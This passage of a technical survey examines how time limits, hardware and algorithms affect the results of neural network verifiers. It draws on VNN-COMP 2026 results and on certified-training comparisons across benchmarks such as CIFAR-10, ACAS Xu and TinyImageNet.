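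SuperSimple solved almost half as many instances as α,β-CROWN without using branch and bound, although it took part in only 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN took part in 24. Konstantin Kaulen, who also proposed the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and stops if none of them settles the property.

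Most of that success comes from attacks. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. More than half of its total, 823 instances, came from safeNLP. On the other 23 benchmarks, it solved 32% of the instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

SuperSimple's results can also help identify benchmarks that have become too easy. On MalBeWare, which uses malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On CORA it solved 147, while the best tools solved 152. A high score on these two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool searches.

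SuperSimple proved no instances on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, largely because the proposers had filtered out the images that plain CROWN can certify. The hardware may explain the rest, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and α,β-CROWN proved several CIFAR-100 instances in under three seconds, probably before any branching.

### How much of the limit do the tools use?

The leading tools solve most instances long before the limit. On ACAS Xu, Vibecheck needed less than ten seconds for at least 184 of the 186 instances, although the limit was 116 seconds for each.

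CIFAR-100 is harder. Of the 141 consecutive instances numbered 42 to 182 in the results, Vibecheck solved 114 within the 100-second limit:

| Time | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| Under 4 s | 21 |
| 7 to 36 s | 89 |
| 43 to 68 s | 4 |
| 68 to 100 s | 0 |

All 21 answers in the first row are counterexamples, and all the others are proofs. Vibecheck solved none of these instances in the last 32 seconds.

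Even the middle row may reflect relatively little search. More than twenty of α,β-CROWN's proofs on this benchmark took between 18.6 and 19.6 seconds. Times this close together suggest that the tool spent most of each run on a fixed series of preliminary steps, since branching time should vary more from image to image.

Slower tools come much closer to the limit. Bright, a verifier that researchers at the University of Kent are still developing, proved more than 40 of the instances numbered 100 to 182, taking between 63 and 96 seconds on each. With a limit of 60 seconds, it would have proved none of them. On the same instances, most of Vibecheck's proofs took between 20 and 35 seconds. The competition gives both tools full points for each proof, so the score doesn't reflect this difference in speed.

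### Challenging Certified Training

One benchmark uses the kind of network evaluated in papers on certified training. Kaulen chose its 60 instances from the 60,000-image run based on how long α,β-CROWN had taken on each. For each of the six networks, Kaulen chose two instances that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out.

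Known timeouts thus make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of the full run. The selection also depends on one verifier, α,β-CROWN, which had already solved 42 of the 60 instances, given enough time. No other tool had a comparable guarantee.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 63% |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 55% |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 33% |
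| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 27% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 18% |

These shares don't estimate the networks' certified accuracy, which ranges from 28% to 66% on the full test sets. If Kaulen had sampled fewer timeouts, every tool's share would probably be higher, even with the same networks and tools.

The average limit is 360 seconds, but NeuralSAT solved one instance after 531 seconds, so some instances must have had much longer limits than others. α,β-CROWN solved at least 23 of its 38 instances in under 70 seconds, including ten in under 10 seconds, and at least three took between 181 and 481 seconds. Long runs matter more here than on CIFAR-100, which is expected because Kaulen built this benchmark to contain slow instances.

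The results don't name the four categories, but the running times strongly suggest that they list each network's ten instances from the fastest category to the slowest. On that reading, at least one tool solved the following numbers:

| Time in the earlier run | Instances | Solved in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 12 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 12 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 18 | 12 |
| Timeout at 1,000 s | 18 | 3 |

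α,β-CROWN had previously solved six instances in 100 to 1,000 seconds, but neither it nor any other tool solved them in the competition. The shorter time limits and slower GPU probably explain why.

All three solved instances in the last row have counterexamples. Only Vibecheck found the first, in 4.2 seconds. α,β-CROWN found the other two in 12 and 29 seconds, after failing to settle either within 1,000 seconds in the earlier run. That run used its standard settings, while teams choose their own settings for the competition. SuperSimple found the same two using only a PGD attack, so a better or luckier attack would have been enough to settle them in the earlier run.

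## How much does certified accuracy change when the limit changes?

Changing the limit usually changes the certified accuracy of networks from certified training by less than a percentage point. After 1,000 seconds per image, few images are still undecided, so even an unlimited search could not add much. The main exception is CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where 0.1% to 14% of the test images may still be undecided, depending on the network. Networks trained only on attacked images can have more than 70% undecided, but their search trees are often so large that doubling the limit barely raises certified accuracy.

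### The shape of the curve

If you record when each answer arrives, one run with a long time limit also gives the results for every shorter limit. Ladner and colleagues publish these times for VNN-COMP 2026. The table uses the times for nnenum, a complete verifier that runs on CPUs, on the first 135 instances of the aircraft benchmark ACAS Xu, which has a limit of 116 seconds.

| Limit | Instances solved | Share | Added since the previous row |
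|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 75 | 56% | |
| 2 s | 85 | 63% | 10 |
| 4 s | 99 | 73% | 14 |
| 8 s | 110 | 81% | 11 |
| 16 s | 124 | 92% | 14 |
| 32 s | 129 | 96% | 5 |
| 64 s | 131 | 97% | 2 |
| 116 s | 134 | 99% | 3 |

More than half of the answers arrive in the first second. In these cases a quick search finds a counterexample, or the first bounds are already tight enough for a proof. The share then rises steadily as nnenum finishes small searches. After 16 seconds the curve flattens, and the remaining 100 seconds of the limit add only ten instances. (On the one instance missing from the last row, nnenum incurred a penalty.)

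The curve for image classifiers is similar but covers a longer time scale. On ResNet6-A, for example, an initial bound certified 30% of the images in under a second each, and MN-BaB's full search raised this to 55% with a limit of 600 seconds.

The height of the first jump depends heavily on how the images were chosen. A full test set contains many images that a quick bound can certify. The proposers removed most of these from the competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, so the first jump there consists almost entirely of counterexamples, and the proofs come later.

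### What would a shorter limit lose?

Most papers publish only total running times, but a total still limits how many answers could have been slow. If the solved instances took S seconds in total, at most S/t of them took longer than t seconds.

We apply this to the 2025 measurements of α,β-CROWN by Kaulen and colleagues, which used a limit of 600 seconds. We subtract 600 seconds for each unsolved instance from the total time to get the time spent on solved instances. The last column gives the largest number of solved instances that could have gone unsolved with a limit of 300 seconds.

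| Benchmark | Instances | Solved | Time on solved instances | Most that could have taken over 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 500 | 251 | 0.4 h | 4 |
| Marabou | 500 | 193 | 0.6 h | 6 |
| ResNet 2B | 703 | 619 | 1.2 h | 13 |
| TinyImageNet | 500 | 421 | 1.5 h | 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 | 1.6 h | 18 |
| Oval21 | 500 | 210 | 2.1 h | 25 |
| 5 100 | 960 | 868 | 16.1 h | 193 |

ResNet 2B is the most useful row because its 703 instances are all the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 of CIFAR-10. Halving the time limit would have lost at most 13 of those images, or 1.3 points of certified accuracy, and saved about 7 of the 15 GPU-hours. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since losing all 13 would require that they took up nearly all the time spent on solved instances.

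These figures are estimates. The last column is too low if some unsolved runs stopped before the limit, as on Conv Big, because the solved instances then took longer than assumed in the table.

For some small networks, halving the time limit may not change certified accuracy. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) ran several methods on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 200 seconds. On one CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Adv-4, β-CROWN certified 46.5% of the images in an average of 0.78 seconds. The paper's percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 images per network. If so, the 93 proofs took about 73 seconds in total, so none of them needed more than half of the limit.

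The average must leave out timeouts, because the attack failed on another 3% of the images that the verifier could not certify, and including these alone would have raised the average to about six seconds. If the average covers the certified images, as the paper's discussion implies, no proof took more than 73 seconds, so a limit of 100 seconds would have given the same certified accuracy.

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark allows a rough comparison of two time limits on the same instances. Of the 42 instances that α,β-CROWN had solved within 1,000 seconds, it apparently solved 36 again in the competition, where the limit averaged 360 seconds. The loss of one in seven is likely much larger than it would be on a full test set, because the benchmark deliberately includes many slow instances. A slower GPU probably also contributed to the loss.

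### Why does each doubling add so little?

Suppose that a verifier has to split on d neurons along every branch before its bounds are tight enough to close it. The tree then has about 2ᵈ⁺¹ subproblems. With c as the time to bound one of them and p as the number in parallel, the earlier cost model gives

T = 2ᵈ⁺¹ × c / p

Solving for the depth gives

d = log₂(T × p / c) − 1

Doubling the time limit T therefore raises d, the depth of the full tree that can be completed, by one. At the rate given earlier for β-CROWN, 0.00044 seconds per subproblem, 1,000 seconds is enough for a full tree of depth 20 and 2,000 seconds for depth 21. Depth 30 would take about 11 days.

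Real trees are thinner than this, because the verifier closes many subproblems soon after creating them. Let b be the average number of subproblems that remain open after splitting one, so b is at most 2. The number of open subproblems then grows roughly as bᵈ, and doubling the time adds

log 2 / log b

levels. This is one level for b = 2, 1.7 levels for b = 1.5 and 3.8 levels for b = 1.2. Tighter bounds lower b, so extra time goes further in a verifier with good bounds. If b stays below 1, the search soon runs out of open subproblems and ends.

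Certified accuracy also depends on how many images need each depth. Suppose the trees are full and 50 images need depth 15, another 50 need depth 16, and so on. Each doubling of the limit then decides 50 more images. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 seconds decides as many additional images as raising it from 1,000 to 2,000, but the second increase takes 100 times as much computation for each image still undecided. On a graph with a logarithmic time axis, the share of images decided would be a straight line.

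With nnenum, the gain is roughly steady up to 16 seconds, at 10 to 14 more instances solved each time the limit doubles. After that the gains fall, partly because only 11 of the 135 instances are left. On harder benchmarks, the number solved can level off while many instances are still open. This happened on Marabou, where most of the open instances probably need search trees much too large to finish within a few more doublings.

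#### When more time helps more than expected

The size of the search tree can depend heavily on which neurons the verifier splits. If it splits a neuron that has no effect on the bound, it gets two subproblems that are both as hard as the original. Ten such splits near the root multiply the remaining work by 1,024, so a search that takes one second without them could take 17 minutes with them. Two images whose trees would be equally large under ideal splitting can therefore have very different running times.

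Finding a counterexample also depends on luck. Zhou and colleagues point out that in ordinary branch and bound, the order of the subproblems doesn't affect the total running time, because a proof has to close all of them. A refutation needs only one bad input, so it can come whenever the search happens to reach the right branch.

Certified accuracy can also jump at certain time limits because some verifiers work in phases. On the "5 100" network, α,β-CROWN spent up to 240 seconds tightening bounds with mixed-integer programs before it began to branch. Solved instances on that network took 67 seconds each on average, compared with 7 seconds on ResNet 2B. A limit of 200 seconds could stop many runs just before the tighter bounds start to help, so raising it to 300 seconds might gain far more than the usual handful of instances.

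### What could a longer limit add at most?

With a longer limit, the verifier can newly certify only images it had left undecided, so the gain can't exceed the difference between the attack upper bound and the certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues certified networks from six training methods with MN-BaB at 1,000 seconds per image. STAPS, the one method in the table not yet described, combines TAPS and SABR. The table gives the maximum possible gain in percentage points.

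| Training method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 0.71 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 1.88 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| SABR | 0.78 | 1.95 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.65 | 3.28 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

In 20 of the 24 cases the ceiling is below one point. The other four are all at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and come from the methods that mix attacks with interval bounds. These methods have the highest certified accuracies at that radius, but the verifier has more work to do on their networks.

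Certified accuracy is approximately zero for the CNN-7 trained only with PGD attacks at the same radius, so it can rise by at most about 72 points.

A longer limit could raise certified accuracy more for the six newer MTL-IBP networks in the 60,000-image run that Ladner and colleagues describe. If every timeout became a proof, certified accuracy at 2/255 would rise by 6.58 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 CNN-7, from 66.04% to 72.62%, and by 14.33 points for its wider version. At 8/255, it would rise by only about 1.3 points for either network.

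#### What would it cost?

That network has 658 timeouts. Giving each another 1,000 seconds would take up to 183 GPU-hours, or about $550 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, if the verifier can save its search and resume it later. If it has to start over with a limit of 2,000 seconds, those runs would take up to 366 GPU-hours.

If all 658 images were provable within the extra time, each additional point of certified accuracy would take about 28 GPU-hours. A more cautious guess is that the verifier would settle a tenth of the timeouts in the second 1,000 seconds, with 50 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Certified accuracy would then rise by half a point and require roughly 175 GPU-hours, or 350 GPU-hours per point. Doubling the limit again, to 4,000 seconds, would take up to another 329 GPU-hours for the 592 images still undecided.

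At 8/255, a longer limit would take much less GPU time. The CNN-7 for that radius has 134 timeouts, so doubling its limit would take at most 37 GPU-hours but could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.34 points.

#### Why the ceiling is out of reach

Some of the timeouts hide counterexamples, and finding one lowers the upper bound without raising certified accuracy.

The competition results suggest that this is common. Competing tools apparently solved three of the 18 earlier timeouts in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, all by finding counterexamples. If one in six timeouts of the CIFAR-10 CNN-7 at 2/255 also had a counterexample, the most its certified accuracy could gain from a longer limit would fall from 6.58 points to about 5.5.

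This is a very rough estimate. Three successes in a random sample of 18 are consistent with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 41%. The benchmark also takes three timeouts from each network, even though one network had more than ten times as many as another. The remaining 15 instances may contain counterexamples that no tool found, so the true share could well be higher than one in six.

Images whose smallest margin in the ball is close to zero, whether positive or negative, tend to be undecided when time runs out, so the slow images can be expected to include both robust and non-robust ones. To prove that an image is robust, the verifier's bound must be off by less than the smallest margin. If that margin is 2, a loose bound is enough, but if it is 0.01, the bound must be almost exact, which takes many splits. If the smallest margin is −0.01, counterexamples may occupy only a tiny part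 of the ball, and an attack can easily miss them.

### More time, faster hardware or a better algorithm

A verifier can process about T × p / c subproblems within a limit of T seconds. Doubling the limit doubles this number, and so does hardware that bounds subproblems twice as fast. The verifier searches the same tree in much the same way in both cases, so it should certify nearly the same images. Faster hardware therefore has the same diminishing returns as a longer limit.

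A faster GPU and a longer time limit aren't perfectly interchangeable, because a faster GPU doesn't speed up the work on the CPU, and a longer limit doesn't help a search that runs out of memory.

A better algorithm reduces the number of subproblems that a proof needs. If tighter bounds let the search stop ten levels earlier in a full binary tree, they reduce the number of subproblems by a factor of about 1,000, though computing the tighter bounds offsets some of the time saved. The saving also differs from image to image, so a new algorithm can certify some images that earlier ones could not certify within any practical time limit.

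Bunel and colleagues reported in 2020 that their best branch-and-bound method decided 98.40% of the ACAS Xu properties within one hour. Reluplex, an earlier verifier, decided 79.26% in two hours, so twice the time fell far short of making up for its weaker algorithm. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances of the competition's version of ACAS Xu within 116 seconds. Faster hardware contributed to that later progress, but the networks are small, so much of the gain must come from better bounds and splitting.

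#### Reusing what one branch has proved

Zhou and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they ran three algorithms themselves with the same time limit on a server with one H100. Their own method, BICCOS, extends α,β-CROWN by carrying information from one branch of the search to the others.

Suppose that the verifier has closed the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Then no counterexample anywhere can have both of them off. Write zᵢ = 1 if neuron i is on and zᵢ = 0 if it is off. The verifier can now add the constraint

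z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

to every other subproblem. Such a constraint is called a cutting plane, or cut, because it cuts away part of the relaxed problem without removing any real solution.

This cut is useless by itself in an ordinary search tree. If the verifier split on neuron 1 and then on neuron 3, every other branch already has one of the two switched on, so the constraint holds there. BICCOS tries to strengthen the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the proof still works. If the bound is positive with only neuron 3 off, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, and neuron 3 must be on in any counterexample. The verifier can use this in branches where it has not yet split on neuron 3.

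BICCOS also builds several small trees before the main search and shares the cuts among them. During the main search, it processes the subproblems with the fewest splits first because these produce the shortest and most widely useful cuts.

The table shows the certified accuracy for six CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. GCP-CROWN, an earlier method, takes its cuts from a mixed-integer solver. The MN-BaB figures come from an older paper that used a time limit of 600 seconds.

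| Network | MN-BaB, 600 s | β-CROWN, 200 s | GCP-CROWN, 200 s | BICCOS, 200 s | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 42.5% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 35.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 49.0% | 51.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| CNN-B-Adv | – | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | – | 56.0% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

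On CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS certified seven points more than β-CROWN in the same time. β-CROWN certified about 95 images in an average of 6.4 seconds each, or about 610 seconds in total, so at most six of them can have taken more than 100 seconds. Raising the limit from 100 to 200 seconds therefore added at most three points. If each later doubling also adds at most three, β-CROWN would need at least three more doublings, to a limit of 1,600 seconds, to gain seven points. It would probably need much longer, because six is the maximum number of images that could have taken more than 100 seconds.

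The results for MN-BaB are consistent with this. Its time limit was three times as long as β-CROWN's, but it certified fewer images on all four networks where both have results. The hardware may have differed, but on CNN-A-Mix the gap is 7.5 points.

Part of the gain comes from visiting fewer subproblems. On CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN visited an average of 63,810 subproblems for the images that it certified by branch and bound, and BICCOS visited 9,903, a reduction by a factor of 6.4. This is equivalent to between two and three doublings of the time limit. On CNN-B-Adv, the average fell only from 18,106 to 12,783, even though the gain in certified accuracy was much larger. The averages don't cover the same images, and the ones that only BICCOS could certify are likely to be among the hardest.

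A more elaborate algorithm can also certify fewer images than a simpler one under a fixed limit. On the MNIST network in the same experiments, the basic version of BICCOS certified 76.5% of the images, equal to the attack upper bound. The full version, which decides automatically whether to grow several trees and whether to use cuts from a mixed-integer solver, certified 75.5%. The extra steps take time and may only delay the proof on images that the basic version can already certify. On large networks, the mixed-integer solver may not return any cuts before the time limit, so GCP-CROWN proved no more instances than β-CROWN on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and one fewer on TinyImageNet.

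A better algorithm can make the time limit matter more. Zhou and colleagues note that the instances only BICCOS can verify tend to take longer than the baseline's average, though less than the limit. On CNN-B-Adv, the average time was 6.4 seconds with β-CROWN and 17.8 with BICCOS. By the same calculation as before, up to 19 of BICCOS's roughly 109 proofs could have taken more than 100 seconds, compared with at most six for β-CROWN. Halving the limit could therefore lower certified accuracy on this network by up to 9.5 percentage points with BICCOS and up to three with β-CROWN.

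## Can the time limit change which network or verifier looks better?

The time limit can change which network looks better, because some networks leave many more images undecided than others. The clearest reversal comes from replacing a quick bound with a full search. Once the limit is at least a minute, published rankings of training methods and verifiers mostly stay the same. Tuning and software errors then affect the rankings more than extra time does.

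### Pairs of networks with overlapping intervals

The 60,000-image run that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a standard CNN-7 and a wider one for each dataset and radius. In the table, the upper end of each interval is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts. This assumes that every run that ended before the time limit without a proof found a counterexample.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Timeouts | Interval for true robust accuracy |
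|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

At 2/255 the standard CNN-7 leads the wide network by 5.76 points in certified accuracy, but its range of possible robust accuracy lies inside the wide network's. If 577 of the wide network's 1,433 undecided images are robust and none of the standard network's 658 are, the wide network is more robust.

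That is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the same share q of the undecided images is robust for both networks. The wide network is then ahead if

60.28 + 14.33q > 66.04 + 6.58q

which requires q to be above 0.74. Some timeouts hide counterexamples, so the standard CNN-7 is probably still the more robust network. But the share may well differ between the two, and the certified figures alone don't settle the question.

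On TinyImageNet, the wide network leads by only 54 images. The standard network would overtake it if at least 55 of the standard network's 236 undecided images were robust and none of the wide network's 401 were. But if the same share of each network's undecided images were robust, the wide network's lead could only grow, to at most 2.19 points. Under the same assumption, the standard CNN-7 would stay ahead at 8/255.

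On the same images, one network is certain to be more robust than another only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's upper bound. Some of Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 meet this test. Their IBP network reaches at most 56.10%, CROWN-IBP lies between 57.11% and 57.28%, and TAPS lies between 61.27% and 62.62%, so the order of these three is certain. All three are below SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, whose intervals overlap one another. At 8/255, only CROWN-IBP is clearly behind, and the other five networks' intervals all overlap.

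The network trained only on PGD attacks could be more robust than all six networks from certified training, since its interval at 2/255 runs from about 0% to 72.41%.

Even when the ranking of two networks is settled, the methods that trained them may not rank the same way. Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to half a point, so they disregard smaller differences. The wide network's lead of 0.54 points on TinyImageNet is barely above that threshold.

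### Should an undecided image count as a failure?

There is a good case for counting quick verification as a real advantage of a network. According to the description of the Challenging Certified Training benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report, better certified training has "limited practical value" if nobody can establish the guarantees within a reasonable budget. The CORA verifier's team set a short limit for its own benchmark for a similar reason, since it considers a run of several days for one instance often hard to justify.

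For someone who needs proofs, 66.04% and 60.28% are useful because they measure the share of images this verifier can certify on this hardware in 1,000 seconds each. The standard CNN-7 does better, and its timeouts also took less than half as many GPU-hours.

But these figures depend on the network, the verifier and the budget together. A better verifier could reverse the order without any change to either network. If someone uses a network without certifying each input, its true robustness matters more than how easy that robustness is to prove, because an attacker can exploit only counterexamples that exist. Counting timeouts as failures is reasonable when the goal is to obtain proofs, but it doesn't show that the wide network is easier to attack.

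### Comparisons between training methods

Certified training usually trades some standard accuracy for certified accuracy. If a paper reports one network per method, the result depends on which trade-off its authors chose. In their 2026 comparison, Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front. A network is on the front if no other network matches or beats it on both kinds of accuracy and beats it on at least one. They gave each method the same number of training runs.

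They found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers suggested. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the combined front includes networks trained with IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, it includes only SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR tends to give higher standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP gives the highest certified accuracy.

Running α,β-CROWN on every trained network would have taken far too long, so they ranked the candidates by how much incomplete methods, up to CROWN, could certify. They then ran the complete verifier only on a selection of the best.

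Such a shortcut can be misleading. To test their software, they retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified them with CROWN alone:

| Training method | Certified by CROWN alone | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% |

The two older methods lead without branching, but the two newer ones, MTL-IBP and SABR, lead after a longer search. The original papers on MTL-IBP and SABR report 63.24% and 62.84% with complete verification, while no verifier could certify more than 57.82% for either older method.

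Kaulen and colleagues also used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the quick ranking predicts the final one. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For the MTL-IBP networks, the correlation was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255, where verification needs more branch and bound. There were only ten networks at 2/255, so 0.33 could easily be due to chance.

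The order is much more stable once the verifier has time to branch. On CIFAR-10, a 100-second limit recovered most of the networks on the 1,000-second fronts, while TinyImageNet needed about 250 seconds. Longer limits mostly raised the certified accuracy of the whole front without changing which networks were on it. These networks all had the same architecture, so extra time probably affected them similarly.

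The time limit is more likely to affect comparisons between architectures. In a preliminary experiment with a 300-second limit at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues compared the standard CNN-7 with wider, narrower, deeper and shallower versions. The wide version did very well overall, but more than half of SABR's front consisted of standard CNN-7s, especially where certified accuracy was high. They warn that the short limit may favour smaller models. This may not hold in every case, since narrow MTL-IBP networks took longer on average (16.6 seconds per image) than wide ones (14.0 seconds).

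Tuning can matter far more than the time limit. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues' SABR network had a certified accuracy of 20.96%, which unlimited time could have raised to at most 21.16%. A SABR network from Kaulen and colleagues' 2026 comparison reached 28.86%, and its standard accuracy was also ten points higher. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network was 6.8 points ahead of their SABR network in certified accuracy. The network that Kaulen and colleagues list as its counterpart reached 30.67%, only 1.8 points ahead of their own SABR network.

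### No verifier is best on every network

The broadest comparison of verifiers outside VNN-COMP is *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* by König, Bosman and colleagues (2024). They ran eight complete verifiers, five on CPUs and three on GPUs, and found that the leading tools complement one another and that none consistently dominates. The study is also a chapter of König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025).

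The test set had 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks from earlier papers, with 100 images for each. The main experiments used a perturbation radius of 0.012, or about 3/255, and a time limit of 3,600 seconds. The CPU tools ran on one core with 3 GB of memory, and the GPU tools ran on a GTX 1080 Ti. All tools used their default settings. The experiments took about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years.

Besides solved instances and running time, König used two measures of what each tool adds to a group. The marginal contribution is the number of instances that only that tool solves. The Shapley value is the average number of instances the tool adds, taken over every order in which the tools could join the group. Suppose that tools A and B solve the same three instances and only C solves a fourth. A and B each have a marginal contribution of 0, because either can replace the other, and a Shapley value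 of 1.5. C scores 1 on both.

To compare GPU and CPU tools at equal cost, König also calculated results with the GPU tools' time limit cut to about 77 seconds. This is a reduction by a factor of 46.9, the ratio between two cloud rental prices. The table gives the number of instances solved out of 2,500 per dataset, all on ReLU networks without max-pooling layers. BaDNB is a branch-and-bound method from the OVAL framework.

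| Verifier | MNIST, 3,600 s | MNIST, 77 s | CIFAR-10, 3,600 s | CIFAR-10, 77 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 2,245 | 1,828 | 1,819 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 2,083 | 1,639 | 1,622 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 1,171 | 2,332 | 2,217 |

The best tool differs between the datasets, but within each dataset the tools rank in the same order at both limits. Cutting the time by 98% lost at most 5% of any tool's answers. Many failures were unrelated to time. BaDNB didn't support many of the MNIST networks, and α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB stopped with undefined errors on many CIFAR-10 instances.

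The order does change at very short limits. In König's plots of the share of instances solved against time, MN-BaB solves more MNIST instances early on, but α,β-CROWN solves more in the end. MN-BaB also leads at first on CIFAR-10, before BaDNB overtakes it. Given the table, these changes in order must happen before 77 seconds.

α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances, but its marginal contribution among the GPU tools was zero, because the other two between them solved every one of those instances. On CIFAR-10, removing BaDNB would have lost 250 instances. Combining tools can also solve more instances in the same time. Neurify, the best CPU tool on CIFAR-10, solved 915 instances with a limit of 3,600 seconds per instance. Splitting that time equally between Neurify and VeriNet would have solved 963.

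The CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about certified accuracy, because only 102 of the 2,364 instances that at least one GPU tool solved had proofs. The other 2,262 had counterexamples.

Unsolved instances also dominate the mean running times here, because König counted each one as 3,600 seconds, even if the tool had crashed. α,β-CROWN averaged 96 seconds on the 2,308 MNIST instances that at least one GPU tool solved, and its 61 failures account for 95 of those seconds.

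### Default and tuned settings

König also reanalysed the results of VNN-COMP 2022 and found much less variety among the GPU tools. α,β-CROWN solved the most instances in every category, and neither of the other two GPU tools solved any instance that all the other tools missed. In the category of convolutional and residual networks, however, the CPU tool Marabou solved 36 instances that no other tool could.

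König attributes the difference mostly to the choice of networks, since the competition had only 17 for local robustness. Settings probably matter too, because VNN-COMP teams see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools, including by fixing the kind of errors that stopped α,β-CROWN in König's experiments. Tests with default settings show what an ordinary user can expect, rather than what the algorithm can do with expert tuning.

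Either approach can be fair if it applies to every tool. If developers tune their new verifier while the older ones use default settings, the comparison is much weaker, because the new verifier's lead may come from the tuning.

A verifier's settings can also bias a comparison between networks. Kaulen and colleagues kept α,β-CROWN's standard configuration, apart from the batch size, because tuned settings might have favoured one training method or architecture. They acknowledge that strong results depend on careful tuning, so their certified accuracies may be lower than a tuned verifier would give. Ladner and colleagues list reducing tool tuning among their ideas for future competitions, and researchers have begun to automate the choice of settings.

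### What if earlier results used a longer limit?

In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) had to compare their verifier of the same name with results obtained on a different machine with a longer time limit. The verifier checks a different kind of robustness, in which an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels, so the search is again very large.

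The FocusBranch experiments used a limit of 1,800 seconds per image, or 3,600 for the largest network, where earlier work had allowed five hours. On most networks, the results for competing tools came from the same experiments, under the same limit. For changes of up to five pixels, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 candidate images, and the strongest competitor, an extended version of CoVerD, verified 375.

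Their machine could not run that competitor on the one CIFAR-10 network, so they used its published results and counted every proof that took more than 1,800 seconds as a timeout. They didn't calculate a mean time because the two sets of results came from different machines. FocusBranch verified four of the five candidate images, and the competitor verified three.

This is a sensible way to shorten a limit after the fact, if the earlier paper reported a time for each image and the search didn't depend on the limit. It can't lengthen a limit, because nobody knows what an unfinished run would have found. It also doesn't correct for hardware. If the earlier machine was half as fast, a proof that took 3,000 seconds there would have taken 1,500 on the newer one and should have counted. With only five images, one such proof would have produced a tie.

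The shorter limit probably helped FocusBranch on some of the other networks. On one MNIST network with up to six changed pixels, the competitor verified 9 of 68 images in an average of 1,070 seconds each, while FocusBranch verified 41 in an average of 402 seconds. The competitor's successful proofs took more than half of the limit on average, so a longer limit would likely have let it verify more images. Five hours might have narrowed the gap, though the competitor would have needed 32 more proofs to close it.

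### What to check before comparing two certified figures

A reader needs the following facts about both results:

- the dataset, the perturbation radius and exactly which images the authors tested
- how many images the verifier proved, refuted and left undecided, with timeouts separate from crashes and memory failures
- the time limit, whether it applies to an image or to each rival class, and whether it includes the attack and start-up
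- the verifier's version and settings, and whether anyone tuned them for these networks
- the GPU model, the number of GPUs and CPU cores per run, and the batch size
- how the authors chose the training settings, and how many times they trained each network

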